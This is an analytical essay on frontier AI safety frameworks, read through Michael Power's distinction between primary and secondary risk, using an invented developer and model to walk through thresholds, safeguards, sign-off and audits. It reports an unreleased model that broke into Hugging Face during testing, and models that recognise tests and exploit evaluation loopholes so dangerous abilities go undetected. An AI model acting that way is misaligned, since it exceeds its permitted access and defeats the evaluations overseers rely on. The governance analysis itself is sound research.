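# Secondary risk management in AI safety frameworks

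## What frontier safety frameworks contain

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. The large developers follow roughly the same routine: they test a new model for dangerous abilities, add protections if the results show they are needed, write a report, and have a senior officer approve the release. Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, calls the danger to others primary risk and the organisation's own exposure to blame secondary risk. A step in the routine may reduce primary risk by making a catastrophe less likely, or it may mainly reduce secondary risk by letting the company show afterwards that it took care. A single test or signature can do both.

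### Which harms count

Developers define "catastrophic" differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, sets a much lower bar and includes any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

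OpenAI and Anthropic cover overlapping but different risks, so a model can reach a threshold at one company that the other does not have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is the company's own policy, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Its separate legal document adds the manipulation of public opinion and the loss of human control over a model. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned models (models with aims their developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings. Its table has no separate row for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI first placed a model at its highest level, in 2026.

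### One model from threat to approval

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has just trained a model named Heron. Larkfield's safety staff start from a threat model, a written account of who might do harm and how. In theirs, a person with an undergraduate science degree uses Heron to make and release a known pathogen.

They then turn the threat into a capability threshold, which describes the ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. Anthropic's version covers systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's comparable tier covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because if Larkfield compared Heron with whatever a novice can find today, including rival chatbots, the extra help would seem to shrink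 each time a competitor released a better model, even as the total danger grew.

Larkfield's testers cannot watch a novice build a weapon, so they measure proxies. They set an alarm level of 60 percent, then give Heron 200 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, and it answers 71 percent correctly. (Heron and these figures are invented.) OpenAI also uses proxies with performance levels set in advance, and it acknowledges that a low score can help to rule out an ability but a high score does not establish it. Larkfield therefore brings in biologists for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The results depend on how hard the testers try, since a better prompt or better tools may bring out more ability, and OpenAI treats a one-off measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is ultimately a judgement on all the evidence.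 Larkfield's staff cannot rule out the ability, so they treat Heron as having reached the threshold, as OpenAI has done in such cases.

Safeguards, the measures that make harm less likely or less severe, are the first step that changes how dangerous Heron is. Larkfield trains classifiers, models that screen questions and answers for weapons content. It exempts vetted researchers from this screening and pays outsiders who find ways around it. It also tightens security on Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run Heron without the classifiers. Anthropic lists measures of all these kinds for its own threshold on known weapons.

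*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring system at OpenAI in which classifiers sample every token, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing load. The company now requires it for its most capable models during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. The system was not running on the unreleased model that, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Testing therefore affects primary risk, because a developer that underestimates a model's abilities may leave a safeguard off.

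A developer can stop development if no safeguard is good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among its nine elements. Since February 2026, however, Anthropic's commitments to delay have depended partly on what its competitors do.

Once the filters are in place, Larkfield publishes Heron with a system card that reports the tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, in which it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents an argument in eight numbered claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and then lists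 ways the argument could be wrong. OpenAI records why it finds a risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Larkfield might note that its reasoning would fail if someone published a reliable way past the classifiers. Such a document makes Heron safer when a reader acts on it, for instance when an engineer spots a gap in the argument and fixes the filter, but it serves as proof of diligence even if nobody acts on it.

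To decide whether the remaining risk is too high, Larkfield needs a risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It explains this decision in terms of capability tiers, safety margins and whether safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't specify what probability of harm is acceptable.

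The next step is sign-off, the formal approval by a named person or body. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. Larkfield's officer reads the file on Heron and signs it, and the model goes on sale.

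A year later Larkfield hires an outside firm to review the process. The firm could do a compliance review, which checks whether Larkfield followed its framework, or an adequacy review, which checks whether following it was enough to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic commissions a compliance review about once a year and states that the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It is also working towards having outsiders comment publicly on the reasoning in its Risk Reports. For now it requires itself to seek such comment when the Trust asks, or when a report covers models past Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information.

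Even minor breaches of a safety framework can differ in how much they affect risk. Anthropic (2026) lists in its version history where it fell short of its first policy. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques still matter far more to safety than the three-day delay, because a weak test can miss the ability it is meant to detect.

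### Spread and current versions

OpenAI credits METR with first proposing policies of this type. Anthropic published its first framework on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies promised to publish frameworks. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) presented its own as part of its progress on those commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of this activity is still voluntary, though lawmakers in a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it legally required.

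Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared by November 2026. The company announced version 3.0, a rewrite of the whole text, in February (Anthropic, 2026) and has revised it four times since. More changes may be coming. According to an Arabic-language news report, Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*, Anthropic stated in an amended share-offering document that it was considering updates to keep people in control of the development of its frontier models. This account of the filing is second-hand, so it deserves some caution.

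The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is version 2, of April 15, 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added the separate document for legal duties and said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. In August it announced a rewrite because, as Constantin reports, a text that mostly dates from December 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building. It still applied the existing thresholds two weeks later, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 1, placed the company's Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which requires stronger safeguards. On November 18 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described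 the company's protections at each stage from research to release, but the new framework does not seem to be out.

Other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, have their own frameworks. METR cautions that each developer's approach is distinct, although the policies share some elements.

### Whether they work

There is little evidence that frontier safety frameworks prevent catastrophes, and the figure of 12 companies measures only how widely firms have adopted them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. In a foreword to the same review, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative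 benchmarks and significant gaps in evidence. His remark includes company policies but is not limited to them.

The number of catastrophes is useless as a routine measure of whether a framework works. Suppose a framework cuts the chance that a developer's models cause a catastrophe from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 0.99³, about 97 percent, without the framework and 0.999³, about 99.7 percent, with it. Three such years therefore favour the hypothesis that the framework works by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was below even 1 percent, an observer would need about 300 consecutive years without a catastrophe and would have to assume that the risk stayed constant, although developers replace their models every few months. Even a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for any one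 company's policy, because every developer's models add to the total risk.

Developers can learn more from smaller accidents. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI knew it had left monitoring off because it underestimated a model's abilities, and it changed the rule.

Developers can also measure the safeguards themselves. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to find jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's filters, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and removed the goal from the list in October as complete. Anthropic assessed this result itself. Finding more jailbreaks lets a company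 fix more of them, which plausibly reduces primary risk. The size of the reduction depends on how many capable attackers try, which the comparison did not measure.

Tests for dangerous abilities have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If Heron had detected the test and answered badly, Larkfield could have recorded a score below 60 percent, published the system card, obtained the signature, left the filters off and still complied with its framework.

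## Power's distinction between primary and secondary risk

In Power's original example, an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are right. The primary risk is that the accounts contain a serious error, and the secondary risk is that the auditor misses it and loses money and reputation. Power (2004) argued in *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to British accountants, that professions, insurers and governments were spending more of their effort protecting themselves.

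An auditor who finds a false figure lowers both primary and secondary risk. An audit firm can also lower its secondary risk by turning away a client whose books look doubtful, but this doesn't correct the accounts, and the client may well end up with a less careful auditor. Power lists the choice of clients among the profession's growing preoccupations.

Sometimes the option with the lower primary risk has the higher secondary risk. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, at sea. According to Power, calculations indicated that this option would harm the environment least. Campaigners organised boycotts anyway, especially in Germany, and Shell lost money.

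### From internal checks to guarded wording

Power's account of how organisations become defensive starts with internal controls, the checks a company runs on itself, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment. These checks used to be a private matter. In the 1990s, new guidance in the United States and Britain made them part of how a well-run company accounts for itself. Section 404 of the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, requires directors to evaluate their controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on whether those controls work. A company now needs its two signatures partly to prove to outsiders that it has a system.

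A company needs records to prove that its checks took place. An auditor can't see whether the second person actually thought about the payment but can see a signed form, so the company keeps the form, and then perhaps a log showing that someone checks the forms. Power calls this legalisation. Staff start to treat internal procedures as laws, and companies guard against legal dangers that they partly imagine. Companies keep even more detailed records because they fear for their reputations. Auditors traditionally ignore sums too small to matter, but even a minor fine can badly damage a company's reputation if the press reports it. Power points to the accounting firm Andersen, whose fall seemed to show that a few employees can bring down a whole organisation. If any small event might do that much damage, companies have a reason to document every one.

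The same records show who was responsible for what. A manager can blame a clerk for a missing form even if the payment was fine. Power argues that as procedures become more detailed, people worry more about how a lapse will look and lose sight of the danger the procedure was meant to prevent.

Eventually people stop writing down what they think. Power's clearest example is the university reference, which academics made blander over the years until employers learned so little from it that they hired consultants to look into candidates instead. He expected auditors' reports to become similarly bland, with standard wording and defensive disclaimers. At the invented developer Larkfield, a biologist who believes Heron could help a novice make a weapon might write that some assistance "cannot be excluded under certain conditions". That wording would protect her from blame later, but it would be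 too vague to base a decision on.

Power argues from examples in the lecture and doesn't measure how common secondary risk management is. He began by looking through 20 years of accountancy magazines and calls what he noticed there impressionistic, so the mechanism he describes is a hypothesis to check in each organisation.

### Why sensible choices add up to harm

Power thinks individual teachers, doctors and lawyers are not to blame, and that it is "completely rational" for them to invest in avoiding blame. The problem is that each of them weighs the harm to themselves and ignores the harm to everyone else.

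One of his examples is a set of British rules on money laundering, which the press expected to produce a wave of defensive reports from accountants and lawyers. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a report takes £50 of an accountant's time, and failing to report a real crime would cost her £100,000 in fines and lost work. She is better off filing whenever the chance of a crime is above 50/100,000, or 1 in 2,000. But an investigator also has to read the report, which costs another £150, and catching a real launderer is worth £20,000 to the public. Society therefore benefits from a report only when the chance of a crime is above 200/20,000, or 1 in 100. When the chance is between those two thresholds, filing protects the accountant at a net loss to society. If investigators can read only a limited number of reports, the defensive ones may also keep them from reaching an important one.

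Power worries most about the loss of expert judgement. Society gives professions a monopoly over certain work and in return expects them to make risky calls, some of which will turn out to be wrong. A doctor who hedges every opinion doesn't give her patients the judgement they came for. Each regulation that pushes her towards hedging may be reasonable on its own, but together they make visible compliance a large part of her job.

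It is hard for one person or organisation to stop managing secondary risk while others continue. An academic who writes candid references while her colleagues write bland ones makes her own students look worse, and she gets the complaints. Power concludes that no individual, firm or professional body has a rational reason to stop first.

Power admits that professions have historically lacked accountability, so some of the paperwork he dislikes presumably replaced careless or self-interested judgement. He also accepts that the distinction between primary and secondary risk can look artificial for an organisation whose main asset is its reputation. Whether defensiveness does harm on balance depends on the quality of the judgement it displaced, which he offers no way to measure.

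### Later versions of the idea

In 2004, Power attributed defensive procedures mainly to fear of blame from a demanding public. In the book *Organized uncertainty*, Power (2007) gave a broader explanation, that managing risk has become part of how an organisation looks respectable. Magne (2011), in a review of the same title, quotes Power's view that the trail of documents matters more than any outside inspection. If that is right, a company may behave defensively even when it expects no lawsuit or inspection.

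The book also examines how organisations turn vague uncertainty into manageable items by giving each one a name, a probability, an impact and an owner. This helps managers assign work, but it can also make a danger that nobody understands look as if it is under control.

Magne complains that Power draws mostly on finance and gives little evidence of how different organisations run their risk processes. These processes may vary widely. Arena et al. (2010) note that enterprise risk management (managing risk across a whole organisation) can differ between organisations and within one over time. Banks and audit firms therefore provide weak evidence about an AI developer.

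In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) partly blamed the financial crisis on a poor understanding of "risk appetite", the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear. In the usual view, managers set one level and reduce risk whenever it rises above that level, like a thermostat. Power thought this unrealistic because different parts of an organisation want different amounts of risk and have to negotiate. He also warned that risk managers who follow the audit trail inside their own organisation miss dangers that come from its connections to others. An AI developer could likewise document its own model perfectly but overlook what happens when a customer combines it with a rival's model.

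Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a blog summary with long quotations from Power's essay, includes his description of compliance as "a cognitively comfortable world", even though compliance is hard work. People who have completed every form can feel that they are doing their job, while imagining a new kind of disaster is unpleasant. Somebody can therefore protect the organisation sincerely, without thinking about lawyers, because the routine relieves anxiety.

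Secondary risk can also arise when nothing has gone wrong. In *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity*, Power, Scheytt and colleagues (2009) studied English universities and the bodies that rank them. A university that falls in a ranking loses reputation without having harmed a student, and the researchers argue that universities change their practices in response. AI developers face similar assessments. The assessment of safety frameworks that *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes as the most thorough to date scores twelve developers against 65 criteria. A developer might raise its score by adding a paragraph to its framework, but this would make its models safer only if staff acted differently as a result.

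### Neighbouring theories

Writers on organisations have several other terms for behaviour of this kind, and it is easy to mix them up with Power's.

The political scientist Christopher Hood studies blame avoidance. He describes how officials put a good face on events, pass responsibility to others, or choose policies and routines that are hard to fault. Larkfield's chief executive could avoid blame without any procedure for controlling risk, by giving a clever speech after an accident or letting an outside panel decide whether to release Heron. Power is interested in what happens to such procedures once they also protect the people who run them. He also counts losses that have little to do with blame, such as the cost of a lawsuit that the company wins. Caution can also attract blame. *Business Risk Management in Government*, a paper from the London School of Economics, notes that inquiries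 often find officials taking risks without careful planning, yet critics berate public servants almost as often for being too risk-averse.

*A theory of risk colonisation* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) uses two terms that nearly match Power's. Societal risks are dangers to the public, and institutional risks are dangers to the bodies that regulate them, including a loss of legitimacy. The theory describes a spiral between the two. If a food regulator promises to inspect every restaurant, for example, it can now fail by missing one, so it ranks restaurants by risk to decide which to visit first. Soon it has to defend the ranking as well. Risk gradually comes to define what the regulator works on and how it justifies itself. Power's distinction doesn't depend on such a spiral, and it applies just as well to a single nervous employee.

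The concept of decoupling comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the example of a school. The principal adopts a formal plan for better teaching because outsiders expect one, but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. The plan helps the school look legitimate, while the teaching proceeds independently of it. Decoupling is a gap between what an organisation declares and what it does or achieves, whereas Power's distinction concerns whom a procedure protects.

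The closest parallel in safety research is Rae and Provan's (2019) distinction between activities and results in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. Safety work is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as holding safety meetings, while the safety of work is the prevention of injury. Prevented injuries are extremely hard to count, so evidence that the meetings took place serves as a substitute. Rae and Provan don't conclude that the meetings are pointless, because a company that held none could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough and so could not continue to operate.

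Not all safety work is secondary in Power's sense. Rae and Provan distinguish four kinds, listed in *smoke screen safety*, a blog post hostile to their scheme: affirming that safety matters, proving safety to outsiders, keeping to rules, and physically changing the workplace. Proving safety to outsiders fits Power's idea well, but a meeting at which workers affirm that they care about safety may not protect anyone from anything. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds and had difficulty pursuing physical changes in their organisations. Many could not state an objective for their tasks.

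### Following a policy to the letter

Suppose Larkfield's policy requires staff to give Heron 200 questions, publish the score and obtain an officer's signature. Staff follow the policy exactly and on time, so a compliance review would find nothing wrong. But the officer would have signed whatever the score was, so the procedure's only use is to let Larkfield show afterwards that it tested the model.

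Part of this problem is what the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell call means-ends decoupling, in which people follow a policy that has little to do with the outcome. According to Ali and colleagues, Bromley and Powell distinguish this from cases where people ignore the policy. They expect more means-ends decoupling where outsiders demand transparency, since openly ignoring a policy then looks like a moral failing, and where outcomes are hard to measure. Safety frameworks meet both conditions, since developers publish them and can't judge them by counting catastrophes.

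Breaking a policy can make a model safer. If an engineer at Larkfield discovers a way past the filters and fixes the flaw without filling in the change form, the engineer has departed from the policy but reduced the primary risk. A procedure can also be secondary without any decoupling. If Larkfield installs a filter purely for fear of lawsuits, runs it as the policy requires and stops an attacker, then policy, practice and outcome are consistent.

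### Intention, function and effect

The claim that a safety framework is "designed to demonstrate diligence" may be about intention, function or effect. Intention is what the people who wrote or carried out a procedure wanted from it. Its function is the use the organisation makes of it, which explains why the organisation keeps it. Its effect is what happens because of it.

Power's example of bland references shows that a writer's motive, an institution's reason for keeping a practice, and the practice's effect can differ. An academic might write blandly to avoid a complaint or to be kind to a weak student, and a researcher could find out which only by asking her or reading her emails. The university may keep a bland template because it prevents lawsuits. There would be good evidence for this if the legal department had insisted on the template after employers complained that it was useless.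 To learn the template's effect, a researcher would have to compare how well employers chose candidates, and how many people sued, before and after the university adopted it.

Secondary risk management is best identified by its function. A definition based on intention would be too narrow, because people can protect an organisation without meaning to, as Power's point about comfort shows. Effects are too uncertain to use instead, since a defensive report may fail to protect anybody and may accidentally prevent a disaster.

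A company may also have no single intention. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people working on AI ethics in American industry. These staff had little authority over products and made progress by presenting their proposals as a response to regulation or as quality control. A researcher who wants to protect the public may thus win support for a change from a product manager who wants to protect the company.

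Zhu's study of safety frameworks provides evidence about effect, which people could easily mistake for evidence about intention. Zhu compared old and new versions of the frameworks with each developer's own account of what had changed. Across eight revisions by six developers, Zhu counted 392 substantive changes to commitments. The accounts omitted 30 percent of these changes entirely, and either omitted or only vaguely mentioned 64 percent. They omitted or only vaguely mentioned 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

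Zhu considers this pattern a sign of decoupling, since an organisation that wants to look good would say more about what it adds than about what it loosens. But Zhu declines to infer intent, because the people who write the accounts may be keener on the new measures. The figures show what a reader can learn from a developer's account, not whether the primary risk rose. They also need some caution, because only Zhu and several language models classified the changes, and in one check the agreement on which changes developers had announced in their accounts fell below the usual standard.

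### Four questions to ask about a procedure

Some AI research already refers to Power. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on him to describe organisations that treat risk management as an end in itself rather than a way to reduce risk. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on AI regulation and organisational control, cites two of his books, and Zhu cites one. But no published work seems to have applied his distinction between primary and secondary risk to frontier safety frameworks. The test below is original analysis, and nobody has validated it.

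Outsiders can rarely observe the function of a procedure directly, but they can look for signs of it by asking:

1. What finding would change the decision?
2. Who reads the output?
3. What happens to the person who brings bad news?
4. Would the company keep doing this if nobody outside could see it?

Inside a company, a test reduces danger only if some result would change what people there do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a one in five chance that Heron can help a novice make a weapon. If it can, the expected harm is 100 units. Filters would prevent that harm, but their drawbacks are equivalent to 5 units. Releasing Heron without filters therefore means an average loss of 20 units. If a perfect test leads Larkfield to switch on the filters only when Heron needs them, the average loss falls to 1 unit, a fifth of 5. If Larkfield would release Heron unfiltered whatever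 the result, the average loss stays at 20 however good the test is. An investigator can look for a decision rule that staff wrote before they saw the results, or for past cases in which a result delayed a release.

The readers of a document are a clue to its use. A document can affect the primary risk if engineers get it while they can still change the model. One that goes straight into a file for some future inquiry probably serves to manage secondary risk. Many documents have both kinds of reader, and the order in which they receive it may then be a clue too, since a risk assessment that reaches the press office first is unlikely to have been much use to the engineers.

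A good test with the right readers is still of no use if the tester is afraid to report the result. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies. Dave (all names are pseudonyms) left his job because he expected to have to tell teams to stop a launch and had no protection if he did. Sam said it was risky to call loudly for more caution. Morgan, a former engineer, said no vice-president was willing to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of somebody's product. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the sample may not be typical. The interviewees also mostly worked on matters such as fairness, and the study came out before Anthropic published the first safety framework, so it can't show how developers now treat a biologist who reports that a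 model is dangerous. But it does give a reason to find out, for instance by checking whether people who delayed a launch later got promoted or left.

The clearest way to separate a procedure's uses is to imagine it with no outside audience, but this test can mislead. Publication can itself make people safer, as when a company warns others about a flaw, and that warning would be pointless without an audience. An employee may also keep private notes to protect herself from her boss, even though no outsider will ever see them. The best available evidence is what a company does when outsiders aren't watching. If Larkfield tests the models it sells but not equally capable models that it uses only internally, it probably keeps testing because of publicity.

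A procedure has a real chance of reducing the primary risk if its result can change the decision and the tester can safely report it. Its function is to manage secondary risk if the only people who read it are those who might later judge the company, and the company would drop it as soon as they stopped looking. A procedure may well partly fit both descriptions, and the answers don't add up to a score.

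### Three hard cases

A secret safeguard can still manage secondary risk. Suppose Larkfield installs a monitor that detects customers who ask about a pathogen in small pieces over many weeks, so that no single question looks dangerous. It doesn't announce the monitor because attackers would adapt. Security staff read the alerts and close accounts. This seems to be purely primary risk management, since nobody outside can give Larkfield credit for it. But if the monitor also flags journalists who are trying to get embarrassing answers out of Heron, and staff deal with those alerts first, much of the monitoring protects Larkfield's reputation. An investigator would need to know which alerts staff act on to establish the monitor's function. Secrecy also makes the monitor's effect harder to check, since no outsider will notice if it stops working.

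A published test that a model cannot fail seems to be the opposite case. Larkfield publishes Heron's score on its 200 questions but has set no alarm level, so a score of 95 percent would lead to the same release as a score of 71. The test's function is secondary, because nobody in the company uses the score and Larkfield would stop running the test if it couldn't publish the result. Heron may still be well protected. Perhaps no score matters because Larkfield already puts its strictest filters on every model. The score could also reduce danger by prompting others to act. If it rose from 71 to 95 percent in a year, a government might tighten its checks on who can buy synthetic DNA.

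In the third case, Larkfield's lawyers expect a lawsuit and order a report to show that the company was careful. The investigators find that 40 accounts on the list of vetted researchers, who can use Heron without filters, belong to people who left their laboratories long ago. The intention behind the report was secondary, and so was its function at the time. Its effect depends on how Larkfield uses it. If the lawyers keep the report to themselves, the accounts stay open and the primary risk is unchanged, except that Larkfield now knows about it. If they tell the security team and it closes the accounts, the report has made Heron safer. If the security team then asks for the same check every three months and acts on the results, the check has acquired a primary function that the lawyers did not intend.

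## Capability thresholds and the cost of declaring them crossed

A capability threshold is a developer's written statement of what finding would change its decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict form, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and explains why meeting the standard keeps the risk tolerable. Larkfield might decide that if Heron answers more than 60 percent of the laboratory questions, no more than 1 in 100 attempts to trick its filters may succeed. If the filters can't meet that standard, Larkfield stops work until they can.

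None of this happens unless someone declares the threshold crossed, and that person usually works for the company that will bear the cost.

### Where judgement enters

Vague wording gives a company a lot of discretion in deciding whether a threshold has been crossed. Most developers use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help is meaningful, and Stelling and colleagues scored eight of twelve frameworks at 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their danger signs. OpenAI's threshold for AI systems that improve AI is unusual in including a number. It refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

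A company can also change its framework's wording. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put specific thresholds in a draft framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out, so there was no longer one for Grok 4 to exceed. The order of events doesn't establish a motive, since xAI may have had good reasons to decide that the thresholds were badly chosen.

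The choice of test matters as much as the wording of the threshold. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company instead required staff to make a positive case that a model is far enough from each threshold. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests may miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders can no longer look up the result that would trigger stronger safeguards.

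For some abilities, the natural test is to ask people. Suppose a developer surveys 20 of its own researchers on whether its model could do a junior researcher's job. Many might answer no if asked about the model as it is today, but yes if asked about it after three months of work on better tools. They may also know that a yes could halt their project. The survey can still be informative, but a reader would need to see the exact question and how the developer chose the 20 people.

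Companies also choose a margin, the gap between the alarm level and the point of real danger. If Larkfield's biologists think a model becomes useful to a novice at around 80 percent, an alarm at 60 leaves room for the better prompts and tools that customers will discover later. Raising the alarm to 75 would turn Heron's 71 percent from a crossing into a pass, with no change to the model. Anthropic originally specified a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold. In October 2024 it replaced that figure with informal estimates of how much further work would improve a model's performance, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

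Finally, a company has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. If Larkfield's staff think there is a 30 percent chance that Heron has crossed the threshold, it would count as crossed under a rule that requires a strong case for safety, but not under one that requires proof of danger. Anthropic's 2024 requirement put the burden of proof on those who thought a model was safe. For automated AI research, its current policy treats the threshold as met if the company determines that certain conditions hold, which shifts at least part of the burden to those who think the threshold has been crossed.

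### How much risk a pass leaves

A model that passes its tests may still be dangerous. Suppose again that there is a 30 percent chance that Heron has the dangerous ability. Larkfield's test misses the ability in 40 percent of the models that have it, and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models like Heron, 12 dangerous ones and all 70 harmless ones would pass. If Heron passes, the chance that it is dangerous is therefore 12/82, or about 15 percent. This is half the original estimate, which is useful, but Larkfield would be wrong to write that Heron lacks the ability.

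In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers make this mistake throughout their policies. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of disaster from superintelligent AI, though the views are their own. They examined five frameworks current in March 2025 and inserted words they think are missing. Where Anthropic wrote that a standard "is appropriate" for its models, they would have it write that Anthropic *believes* it is appropriate. They found that none of the five frameworks adequately accounted for dangerous models passing tests, or set out a way to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, including from dangers nobody has thought of.

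Collman and colleagues accept that any such estimate would be a guess, but want it published anyway, with wide uncertainty, so that others can criticise it. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. However, a published probability could give the false comfort that Power warned about. Collman and colleagues also believe that the most likely result of building superintelligence with current knowledge is disaster. Many developers would dispute this, but the point about missed abilities doesn't depend on that belief.

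Stelling and colleagues reached a similar result more systematically, in the study Zhu considers the most thorough to date. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks and for governing the process. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so developers could do much better using practices that already exist.

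Developers did especially badly on risk tolerance, where all twelve scored below 25 percent. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity or documented how it set its tolerance. xAI gave a severity figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no probability, and it set no tolerance for losing control of a model.

Without a tolerance, nobody can check whether a threshold is in the right place. Suppose Larkfield accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a deadly attack using Heron, and expects 20 people a year to attempt one. Each attempt can then have at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. Biologists could debate whether a model that scores 60 percent on the questions would push the chance above that figure, which they couldn't do if Larkfield said only that it won't accept "severe" risk.

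These scores measure companies' written frameworks, which may be more or less careful than their actual practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. The ranking also depends heavily on the method. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

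The study's grading rewards firm promises over phrases such as "may consider", because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it can interpret freely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI tied for the top score, 50 percent, on commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, partly because firm promises had affected its own judgement.

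### Pressure on the people who decide

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its own policy. When version 3.0 came out, he explained his reasons for rewriting the policy.

Anthropic expected it might soon reach two higher thresholds in its old policy. One concerned helping state weapons programmes, and the other concerned dramatically accelerating AI research. Karnofsky wrote that people generally read the policy as requiring protection against state-backed hackers for models past these thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

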